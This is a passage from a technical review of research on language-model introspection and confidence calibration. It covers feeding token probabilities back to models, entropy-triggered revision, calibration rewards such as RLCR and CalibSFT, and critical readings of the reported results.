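Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) take a sceptical view in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They argue that introspection requires privileged access, and that a model must also represent its own representations, not merely react to them. They compare this to a program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only uses those values. They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers did as well as the models using only the input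 embeddings. When they derived new labels from the internal states that were unrelated to the text's meaning, the accuracy of Llama models fell almost to the level achieved by always guessing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues also revisited tests of whether a model notices when an experimenter inserts a concept into its internal states. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual, not specifically a change to their states.

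By these standards, the trivia experiments on Gemma don't settle whether it introspects. Kumaran and colleagues call Gemma's confidence second-order because it uses information beyond the logprobs. But the state at the line break depends on the text of the question and answer. Another model could read that text and judge it just as well, and they didn't test whether one would. Using extra information also doesn't make a signal a representation of another representation. The probability input would come closer to meeting this second condition, because the number attached to "Sydney" describes an earlier output of the same network, but it wouldn't give the model privileged access.

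The most recent evidence shows that a model's internal states can contain information long before the model can report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its internal states for one of them, and asked it which one. They repeated this with versions of the model saved at different stages of pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe on the model's states identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

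The alterations were four times the usual size of a state, far cruder than any natural signal, and the result depended on the layer. When the researchers made them at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model located only 37.7% of them. Even so, the pattern resembles what is known about token probabilities. Llama's states contain a rough record of surprise, and several models' decisions follow something correlated with entropy, but without training, no model has yet been shown to draw specifically on its own probabilities in its reports. For OLMo, ordinary pretraining closed most of the gap at layer 0, although it did not train the model to report on its states.

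## What has happened when probabilities were fed back to a model?

No published experiment seems to train a language model with its own logprobs or entropy as an input. Tirosh and colleagues came close when they trained networks that receive whole token distributions, but those distributions came mostly from another model, and the tests measured accuracy, not confidence. Other experiments give probabilities to a finished model that was not trained to use them. Poor results from these experiments would therefore be only weak evidence against the proposal, while good results would suggest that the probabilities help even without training.

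### A report on the uncertain words

In the closest of these experiments, a model answers a question, receives a list of the tokens it was unsure of, and revises its answer once. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, built this procedure around GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. A program reads the logprobs of the first answer and asks for a revision if any of these conditions holds:

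- The perplexity is above 1.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, so this means a geometric mean probability below about 0.71.
- The entropy at some position is above 1.5.
- At least three tokens have a probability below 0.5.

The model then receives the question, its first answer and a report. For each uncertain token, the report gives its probability, the main alternatives with their probabilities, and the three tokens on either side. One example question asked whether artificial general intelligence was likely by 2030. The model had written "likely" with a probability of 0.28, while "unlikely" had 0.25 and "possible" had 0.20. The entropy at that token was 1.56, high enough to trigger a revision, and the revised answer acknowledged the uncertainty. The report supplies the probability input as text, including the alternatives, but only after the model has finished its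 first answer.

Correa and de Matos chose most of the test questions themselves. These were technical or open-ended questions on subjects such as cryptography and ethical trade-offs. They added small samples from standard benchmarks. People rated the answers for correctness, on a scale that sets a more expensive reasoning model's score at 100%.

| Version | Quality | Share of answers revised |
|---|---|---|
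| Full report | 94.7% | 31.2% |
| Report without the surrounding words | 92.4% | 31.2% |
| Report without the rival tokens | 89.8% | 31.2% |
| No revision | 78.3% | 0% |

The full procedure cost about a third as much as the reasoning model and 1.7 times as much as a single answer.

The table has no comparison in which the model revises its answers without the report. Rereading alone might improve an answer, so the table can't show how much of the 16-point gain came from the probabilities. The best evidence that they mattered is that the score fell by 4.9 points when the report left out the alternatives, even though the model revised the same share of answers.

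There are other reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Correa and de Matos work at Monostate, which builds such tools, and the appendix they cite for their rating criteria doesn't contain any. If only 31.2% of the answers changed, an average gain of 16.4 points overall requires an average gain of about 53 points among the revised answers. Even if every unrevised answer had matched the reasoning model's score, the revised ones would have had to rise from about 30 to 83 on average.

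The revision rate is puzzling too. About 10% of the 50,000 tokens in their sample had a probability below 0.4, so a 50-token answer would contain about five such tokens, and three are enough to trigger a revision. Unless the improbable tokens were concentrated in a few answers, the program should have triggered revisions far more often than 31% of the time. Correa and de Matos also report an ECE of 0.088 for the tokens, but that is the unweighted sum of the gaps in their five bins. Weighting each bin by its size gives about 0.02. It is also unclear what makes a single token of an open-ended answer correct. So the experiment shows that the text design is easy to build, but it is weak evidence that the design works.

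### Returning sampled answers

A program can also feed back to the model whole answers that the model might have given. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can describe the range of its possible answers in a sentence. A good description might be that the main city of France is Paris with 75% confidence, but could also be Toulouse or Marseille.

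To score a description, the scoring method samples a new answer from the model and hides one of its words. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the description contains the same information as the samples, the two guesses should have the same probabilities. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities. It ranked a full description above one that left out some possibilities on 94.2% of questions, so it can detect fairly small omissions.

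By this measure, even strong reasoning models were poor at describing their own range of answers directly, but sampling several answers and then summarizing them produced faithful descriptions. This is relevant to the objection that the probability input is redundant because the model's weights and the question already determine how often it would give each answer. The models couldn't describe that range well until they had sampled answers as input. The result supports giving models information about their own output as readable input. It doesn't show that logprobs would be enough, because the logprobs of one answer may lack information that several answers contain.

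### Confidence scores from other agents

In *DebUnc*, Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024) passed probabilities between copies of a model instead of back to the copy that produced them. Three copies answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer. After each round, a program computes the average entropy of each answer's tokens and shares it with the other copies in one of two forms.

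In the text form, the program turns each copy's average entropy into a confidence score from 1 to 10, with lower entropy giving a higher score. Average entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would become scores of 7, 4 and 4. The scores always average about 5, so three copies with equal entropy each get a 5, whether they are all confident or all guessing.

In the other form, the program changes the copies' attention weights instead of giving the copies a number. These weights control how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. The program divides the weights on each answer's tokens by that answer's entropy, then rescales all the weights so that their total stays the same. The weights on an answer with an entropy of 0.2 are therefore multiplied by a factor twice as large as those on an answer with an entropy of 0.4.

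Yoffe and colleagues also tried a score that was always accurate, which requires knowing the right answers. When written as text, this score was 10 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one. The table gives average accuracy over several benchmarks, with 100 questions from each and five runs.

| How copies received the confidence | Mistral-7B, entropy | Mistral-7B, perfect score | Llama-3-8B, entropy | Llama-3-8B, perfect score |
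|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| As text | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Through attention | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With real entropies, the gains were at most 0.02, about the margin of error. The entropies themselves were poor evidence, with an average AUROC of only 0.63.

The result with the perfect score is more informative. The text given to each copy showed exactly which answers were right, yet accuracy rose by only 0.04. The same information raised accuracy by 0.09 to 0.14 when the program applied it through attention, so the right answer was often available and the copies did not adopt it. These models made poor use of a written confidence score. That was partly reasonable, since they had no evidence that the score was reliable, and confidence scores in ordinary text often aren't. Training on the numbers is meant to fix this. Both models are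 also small and more than two years old, and current ones would probably follow a written score better.

### Blending the rivals into the next input

Mixture of Inputs, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, replaces the sampled token's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings $e_i$ of all tokens in the vocabulary:

$$h = \sum_i w_i\, e_i.$$

The weights come from a Bayesian calculation that treats the model's distribution as a prior belief and the sampled token as an observation. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, and let $\bar H$ be the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of weights that add up to 1. It works like a tally of earlier observations, in which each token starts with a count of $\bar H p_i$. The sampled token then receives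 a further count of $\beta + 1 - \bar H$, where $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The total count is $\beta + 1$, and each token's weight is its share of that total:

$$w_i = \frac{\bar H\, p_i + (\beta + 1 - \bar H)\, o_i}{\beta + 1},$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. When the model is certain, $\bar H$ is 0 and the input is just the sampled token's embedding. The more uncertain the model is, the more weight the rivals get.

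Suppose the vocabulary contains only Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with the probabilities from the Australian example, and the sampler draws Sydney. The entropy is 0.845 and log 3 is 1.099, so $\bar H$ is 0.769. With $\beta = 1$, the weight of Sydney is (0.769 × 0.40 + 1.231) / 2 = 0.769. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more realistic vocabulary in which all other tokens have zero probability.

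| Token | Probability | Weight, 3-token vocabulary | Weight, 100,000-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.55 | 0.212 | 0.020 |
| Sydney (drawn) | 0.40 | 0.769 | 0.978 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

If the model had given Sydney a probability of 0.99, Sydney's weight would be almost exactly 1 in both cases. So the vector differs depending on whether Sydney was an unlucky draw or a firm misconception, and it also shows that Canberra was the main alternative. But the difference is small with a realistic vocabulary, because dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size shrinks $\bar H$. Canberra then contributes only 2% of the mixture, even though it was the most likely token.

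Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on four open models of 27 to 49 billion parameters, using competition mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, graduate-level science questions and programming. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and the average gain across all 16 was 1.8 percentage points. The extra computation slowed generation by less than 4%.

Part of that gain may come from tuning. For mathematics and puzzles, the researchers reported each method's best result from a grid of settings. The grid had 12 combinations for ordinary generation and 72 for Mixture of Inputs, which also has $\beta$. The average gain was 2.3 points on those two tasks and 1.3 on the other two, where the settings were fixed in advance. Mixture of Inputs scored higher in all eight fixed-setting comparisons, so the effect is probably real but small.

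Zhuang and colleagues also tried using the probabilities as weights, with no extra weight for the sampled token. Average accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points for three of the models and rose by 1.3 for Gemma 3 27B. The Nemotron model's programming score fell from 39.9% to 16.0%. A possible reason is that the input no longer showed which token had been sampled. In the Australian example, the next input would be 55% Canberra and 40% Sydney whichever city was now in the text. A fed-back distribution therefore has to accompany the sampled token rather than replace it. They also tried feeding back internal states, but the models couldn't use them without retraining.

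*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) describes a more general family of such methods. At each step, the program selects $k$ tokens, either the most probable ones or a random draw without repeats, and combines their embeddings into one input. It returns to ordinary generation when a stopping rule is met. During mixing, no single token represents the step, so there is no chosen token whose logprob could be reported.

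Mixture of Inputs is close to the vector design, but Zhuang and colleagues measured only accuracy, and the method seems better suited to improving accuracy than to estimating confidence. The blended vector gives the network information about the other tokens it might have written. To estimate how likely "Sydney" had been, the network would have to work out the weights from that vector, which it has not been trained to do.

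### Adding probabilities to an error detector

Only one of the error-detector experiments trains a network to use token probabilities alongside internal states. Niu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal states whether the model's answer is wrong. This detector scores each token of the answer, and its prediction depends on the highest-scoring tenth or so, since a wrong answer may contain only one or two wrong words. As described earlier, they supplied uncertainty by scaling each token's state before passing it to the detector.

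The table compares three measures of uncertainty by the detector's AUROC on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The language models are Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Measure used for scaling | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, SQuAD | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.883 | 0.813 |
| Probability of each token | 0.856 | 0.782 | 0.884 | 0.825 |
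| Average surprise over the answer | 0.871 | 0.787 | 0.897 | 0.831 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

The probability of each token added almost nothing. Three of the four changes are 0.002 or less, and with about 400 test questions per dataset, even the fourth could be due to chance. We would expect this if the redundancy objection is right, because the detector reads the state at each token, and that state may already reflect the token's probability.

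But average surprise raised the AUROC by a mean of 0.013, although the program computes it from the same token probabilities. The detector scores tokens one at a time, and the average gives it information about the rest of the answer that a single token's probability mostly lacks. A language model wouldn't need the program to compute an average, because its attention layers can combine the logprobs of many tokens. Scaling is also an awkward way to supply a probability. A token with a probability of 0.4 gets its state multiplied by 1.4, and the detector has to infer that factor from a vector whose length also varies for other reasons. Adding the probability as a separate entry in the vector would have been a fairer test.

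Agreement among sampled answers helped most, which fits the results of Kirchhof and colleagues.

The first row of the table may be a bigger problem for the proposal than the second. Without any probabilities, the detector's AUROC was 0.12 to 0.16 higher than that of average surprise alone. In these models, the internal states apparently contain much more evidence about correctness than the token probabilities do. In the abstention study, the probe on Gemma's states did no better than token probability, but it read the states before the model had answered, while Niu and colleagues' detector reads the answer itself. They also had about 2,000 labeled answers from each dataset to train on. A developer with such labels might do better to give the model the detector's score instead of logprobs.

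### When only outside code sees the number

Many systems that use a model's uncertainty never give it to the model. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025), a program measures the entropy at each step and samples more continuations when it is high, but the model gets no sign that it was high. Such systems can't show whether a model would understand its own probabilities. Some of them do help supply the comparison missing from the Entropy-Guided Loop experiment, because they show what happens when a model reviews its work without a report of its uncertainty.

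Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A program tracked the model's confidence over a sliding window of recent tokens and interrupted the model when its confidence fell below a threshold. The model then received a prompt with the problem, its reasoning so far and instructions to find and correct any mistake. The prompt contained no probabilities, although its arrival was a hint that something might be wrong.

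| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Interrupted attempts that ended in a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the attempt | 73.3% | – |
| Go back one sentence and try again | 76.7% | 35.4% |
| Ask the model to review its reasoning | 83.3% | 65.8% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 6.6-point difference between the last two rows is just two problems. The difference in rescued attempts is stronger evidence, since each problem had 16 attempts that the program could interrupt. A well-timed request to review can evidently help a lot without any report.

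Asking a model to revise regardless of its uncertainty does much less. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its complete draft. Across four models and six tests of mathematics, science and programming, Self-Refine raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, and lowered it in nine of the 24 cases. So the Entropy-Guided Loop's 16-point gain is unlikely to come from a second attempt alone, if its questions resemble these. But they may differ, because people who rate open-ended answers might prefer a revision with a more careful tone, whereas only the right result counts on a mathematics test.

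Mu and colleagues propose a method in which the program pauses when the entropy jumps far above its recent average. It then makes a small correction to the network's last internal state to lower the entropy while keeping the text so far probable. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points in the same 24 cases. The model never receives the entropy as an input. Combining this method with the probability input might make the logprobs less useful, because the correction makes the model more certain whether or not it is about to choose the right token.

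Acting on uncertainty can also fail. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested three code-writing models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. A probe reads the model's internal states, not its token probabilities, and estimates how much the model's solutions to a problem would vary. If the estimate is too high, a program has the model write new solutions, up to five attempts, and stops when the estimate is low enough. The model isn't shown the estimate or asked to look for errors.

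The share of problems solved fell in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that weak uncertainty signals are actively harmful when they trigger corrections on their own. The procedure clearly didn't help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. One benchmark had only 31 test problems, and two of the three drops there were of one problem each. On the other, with 155 problems, two models lost five and six problems and the third gained nine.

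Rakasi and colleagues attribute the losses to how the program makes new attempts. It writes the first solution by choosing the most probable token at each step, but it samples the replacements randomly, and these tend to be worse. Since the probe can't reliably tell a wrong solution from a right one that looks uncertain, the program often replaces good code with bad. Rerunning the model until its code passed the tests raised the score in all six cases, but this method uses the test results directly to decide when to stop.

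The experiment is therefore better evidence that a fixed rule is risky than that the signal is worthless. The program could only keep a solution or sample another. A model given the same estimate could also check the doubtful line, or keep its answer but express less confidence.

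## How far does calibration training get without the extra input?

The experiments described so far gave probabilities to models that had mostly not learned to use them. A developer could instead train a model to state its confidence more accurately using the information it already has. If that works well enough, the probability input would add little, so models given the input need to outperform models trained this way.

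This line of work began in 2022, when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. A single answer is only right or wrong, so it doesn't provide a confidence level to train on. They instead used GPT-3's average accuracy on each type of problem as the target, which meant every question of the same type had the same target, however hard it was. Later methods avoid the need for a target by choosing the penalty carefully.

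### Making honesty the best policy

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence $c$. The average squared error is the Brier score from earlier, $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Only the first term depends on the stated confidence, so the penalty is lowest when the model states $c = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The absolute error isn't proper. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, its average is $0.4(1-c) + 0.6c = 0.4 + 0.2c$, which is lowest at $c = 0$. A model trained on it would learn to state 0 for answers that are probably wrong and 1 for answers that are probably right.

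A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating its chance of being right as accurately as it can, but doesn't help it distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model can't distinguish them at all, it scores best by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

A language model states its confidence by writing a token such as "40", so the rule has to apply to tokens. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this by averaging the squared error over all the confidence tokens the model might have written:

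$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

$q_i$ is the probability the model gives to confidence token $i$, and $z$ is the outcome (1 or 0), as before. With $N = 100$, the tokens are percentages. The table gives an example of a model that uses only three of them, for questions it gets right 40% of the time.

| Confidence token | Probability | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
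|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The model's average loss is 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.42. It falls to 0.24 if the model always writes "40", and no other choice does better.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training.

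| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Llama and 0.6 for the other two. The choice of training questions also mattered. When Llama trained on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its average AUROC was 0.641.

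### Adding honesty to the reward

Reinforcement learning can use the same rule. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error from this reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

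It might seem that a model could earn more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. But the average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when the model states $c = p$ and picks the answer with the largest $p$. An answer with a 40% chance earns 0.16 on average if the model states 40%, and −0.09 if it states 90%. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

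This doesn't hold for every proper rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would still earn 0. The model would therefore earn more from a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

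They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then gives its confidence as a number. The table compares this model with one trained only for correctness. The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict from the text whether the correctness-only model's answer is right. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

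| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, average probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, rated by the classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR model, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR hardly reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the correctness reward alone. On the other datasets, it was 56.2% with RLCR and 53.9% with the correctness reward alone. The correctness-only model must have stated almost 100% confidence in every answer, because its ECE equals its error rate in both settings.

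Damani and colleagues say that the answer-token probabilities perform poorly, and an ECE of 0.36 supports this. But on HotpotQA the probabilities have the highest AUROC in the table. Without any training for the purpose, they ranked answers better than both RLCR's stated confidence and a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on thousands of labeled answers. The classifier received the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the probabilities. This advantage disappears on the other datasets, perhaps because several are mathematics tests, where the answer tokens mostly copy a result from the working.

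RLCR's ECE of 0.03 also makes its confidence look more informative than it is. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. A model with the same 62% accuracy that stated 62% confidence every time would have scored 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. Most of the improvement over the correctness-only model's 0.37 therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and only a little from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

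*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but asks for a confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

### Why models keep repeating a few numbers

As described at the start, reasoning models state a handful of high numbers before this training and often keep doing so afterwards. Wang and colleagues trace this to how reinforcement learning updates a model. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push on that value's score $s_i$ (the number that goes into the softmax) is

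$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training gives little push toward a value that the model rarely states, however good that value would be. For example, a model might be right 40% of the time but state 90% in 98 cases out of 100 and 40% in the other two. The push toward 40% is then 0.02 × 0.245 = 0.005. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.0625, about 13 times as strong. The loss in *ConfTuner* has the same gradient with the sign reversed, so it has the same weakness, but it is computed over every value at once, which avoids sampling noise.

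Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model first answers each question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 40% of the attempts were right, right responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, so the model's best overall confidence for the question stays the same, but the model also learns to give right responses higher confidence than wrong ones.

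The training set then contains the same number of responses for each target value, so the model practices using the whole scale. It learns to state low confidence after wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning.

They tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and on eight others covering factual questions and general reasoning. All the training questions were mathematical.

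| Training | Math: accuracy | Math: AUROC | Math: ECE | Other: accuracy | Other: AUROC | Other: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
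| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

RLCR alone raises AUROC in the table, although the curve Wang and colleagues recorded during training was flat. The two aren't directly comparable because the curve came from the training questions, while the table uses separate benchmarks.

CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE for four other reinforcement learning methods, on both groups of benchmarks. The stated values became more varied, as intended. On the mathematics benchmarks, the exponential of the entropy of RLCR's stated values rose from 7 to 49 with CalibSFT, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over 7 values to an even spread over 49.

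An AUROC of 0.863 is high, and it leaves the probability input less room to help in mathematics than the results for untrained models suggested. The gains carried over only partly to the other benchmarks, where CalibSFT alone made discrimination worse and the full procedure reached an AUROC of only 0.713. On NQOpen, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, ECE was still 0.31.

### Token probabilities as a lesson instead of an input

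A developer can also use token probabilities during training without showing them to the model, for example by training it to state the geometric mean of its own token probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared this training target with others, using 5,400 responses from Qwen3-8B and the same training procedure for each. The results are averages over the mathematics benchmarks.

| Target for stated confidence | AUROC after training | Brier score after training |
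|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.747 | 0.242 |
| Share of attempts at the question that were right | 0.735 | 0.192 |
| CalibSFT's average | 0.797 | 0.177 |

The token-probability targets themselves had an AUROC of only 0.52 on a comparison set with exactly one right and one wrong response to each question. The average probability of a long response therefore barely separates a good attempt at a problem from a bad attempt at the same problem, which is another reason to supply a logprob for every token instead of an average. The result doesn't rule out other uses of token probabilities, because information about a question's difficulty can't help on this set. Even the share of right attempts at each question scores 0.50 there by construction, although it is informative when questions differ.

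Using a probability as a target also trains the model to reproduce any errors in it. About 91% of these targets lay between 0.7 and 0.9, although half the responses were wrong. A model that received the probability as an input could learn to correct it.

Other methods turn the probabilities into a reward. In reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF), a method from 2025, a program ranks several of the model's solutions by the probability the model gave to their final answers. Training then favors the top-ranked solutions. This needs no answer key, but it can't correct a firm misconception. If the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, rewarding its confidence pushes that probability higher.

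Training can also improve the token probabilities themselves. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, start from the idea that a model may be overconfident because it has overlooked a second meaning of the question, as in "Where is the bank?" For each of four kinds of ambiguity, they averaged the differences between models' internal states on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites of them, which gave four directions in the network's internal space. Their method, DART, then trains the model on questions and answers while penalizing changes to its internal states outside these directions. The penalty has more weight when the model already gives the right answer a high probability.

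On AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have several readings, DART reduced Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error from 0.543 to 0.090. The error was measured with a version of ECE that doesn't need bins, using the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as the model's confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions reached 0.127, and DART with random directions reached 0.136, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning and the ambiguity directions added a little. On multiple-choice tests, simple rescaling of the probabilities also removed much of the error. Stated confidence generally improved less than the probabilities did. DART could complement the probability input, because it improves the numbers that the program would pass back but does less for the confidence the model states.

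### Is a signal missing, or does the model express it badly?

If a model already contains good evidence about whether its answers are correct and just fails to express it, training should be enough. The probability input is more useful if the model lacks that evidence or can't access it.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that training sharpens a signal the model already has. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward multiplied out. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. (Their other evaluations put the ECE after training anywhere from 0.036 to 0.133.)

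They then compared the network before and after training. Training changed its output probabilities mainly at the digit that states the confidence and hardly at all in the reasoning. The pattern of internal states at that digit across examples stayed almost the same in every layer. Replacing the state at the digit with another had almost no effect, while replacing a state at a random point in the reasoning had a larger one. The model therefore probably bases its stated confidence on information from many earlier positions.

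This is consistent with the signal already being there, but doesn't prove it. Guo and colleagues call the replacement experiment only suggestive, and a measure of overall similarity can miss a small new component that strongly affects one number. A behavioral result is easier to interpret. Before training, the correlation between the model's stated confidence and the share of its attempts that were right was 0.18. Averaging the stated confidence over several attempts raised this to 0.31, so some of the signal was already present but obscured by noise. Training raised the two correlations to 0.52 and 0.56.

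They also trained a version that writes a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. From their figures, the marker appeared in 46% of wrong answers before training and 82% after, but it also went from 3% to 36% of right answers. So the model mostly learned to use the marker more often, and did not get much better at using it on wrong answers rather than right ones. Accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this is hard to interpret because 41% of responses lacked the required answer line before training and almost none did afterwards.

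*ConfTuner* probably has the best test of whether the model already contained the information it needed before calibration training. Li and colleagues left Llama's network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its final state after the answer. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.592, the better of two such classifiers reached 0.656, and training the network itself reached 0.674. The classifier therefore achieved more than three quarters of the improvement without changing the network. They also asked the original model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. This had an AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as after training, but an ECE of 0.343 against 0.108. For Llama, then, training mostly taught the model to express information it already contained on a better-calibrated scale.

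But the trained model may still miss useful information. Llama, trained in this way, also rated answers written by GPT-4o, and did slightly better than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.595), even though it had only the text to go on. Much of what this training teaches therefore seems to be a judgment that any careful reader could make without the writer's token probabilities.

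The HotpotQA result from Damani and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since answer-token probabilities ranked answers better than either the trained model or the trained classifier. The formula used earlier for Gemma can roughly estimate what combining the signals could add. Suppose RLCR's stated confidence, at 0.69, and the answer-token probabilities, at 0.72, applied to the same answers. If the two signals had a correlation of 0.2 within the right answers and within the wrong answers, as in Gemma, the combination would reach about 0.76. With a correlation of 0.5 it would reach 0.74, and with 0.8 it would add almost nothing to the 0.72. These estimates are only a guide, because nobody has reported the correlation for a model trained in this way and the two figures come from different models.

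The remaining error on unfamiliar questions is harder to attribute. Guo and colleagues' trained model got 28% of the questions right on one factual dataset and 68% on TriviaQA, but its average stated confidence was only slightly higher on TriviaQA, at about 48% compared with 44%. Token probabilities might help, since they are evidence about the particular answer, but in Damani and colleagues' results they ranked answers on unfamiliar datasets worse than RLCR did.

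Most of the overconfidence seems to come from models expressing their confidence poorly, and developers can fix much of that without a new input. The reason to add the probability input is to improve discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The case for it looks strongest for short factual answers, where trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters still have an AUROC of around 0.7 and the token probabilities seem to contain information that their stated confidence lacks. A gain of 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC would be plausible there. There is less to gain in mathematics, where training already reaches an AUROC of 0.86 and the probability of the final answer is often close to 1 whether it is right or wrong.

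## What would the extra input change during feedback training?

Adding the probability input to calibration training would require few code changes, because most reinforcement learning systems already record token probabilities. Whether a model would learn to use them depends mainly on the reward.

### One training step

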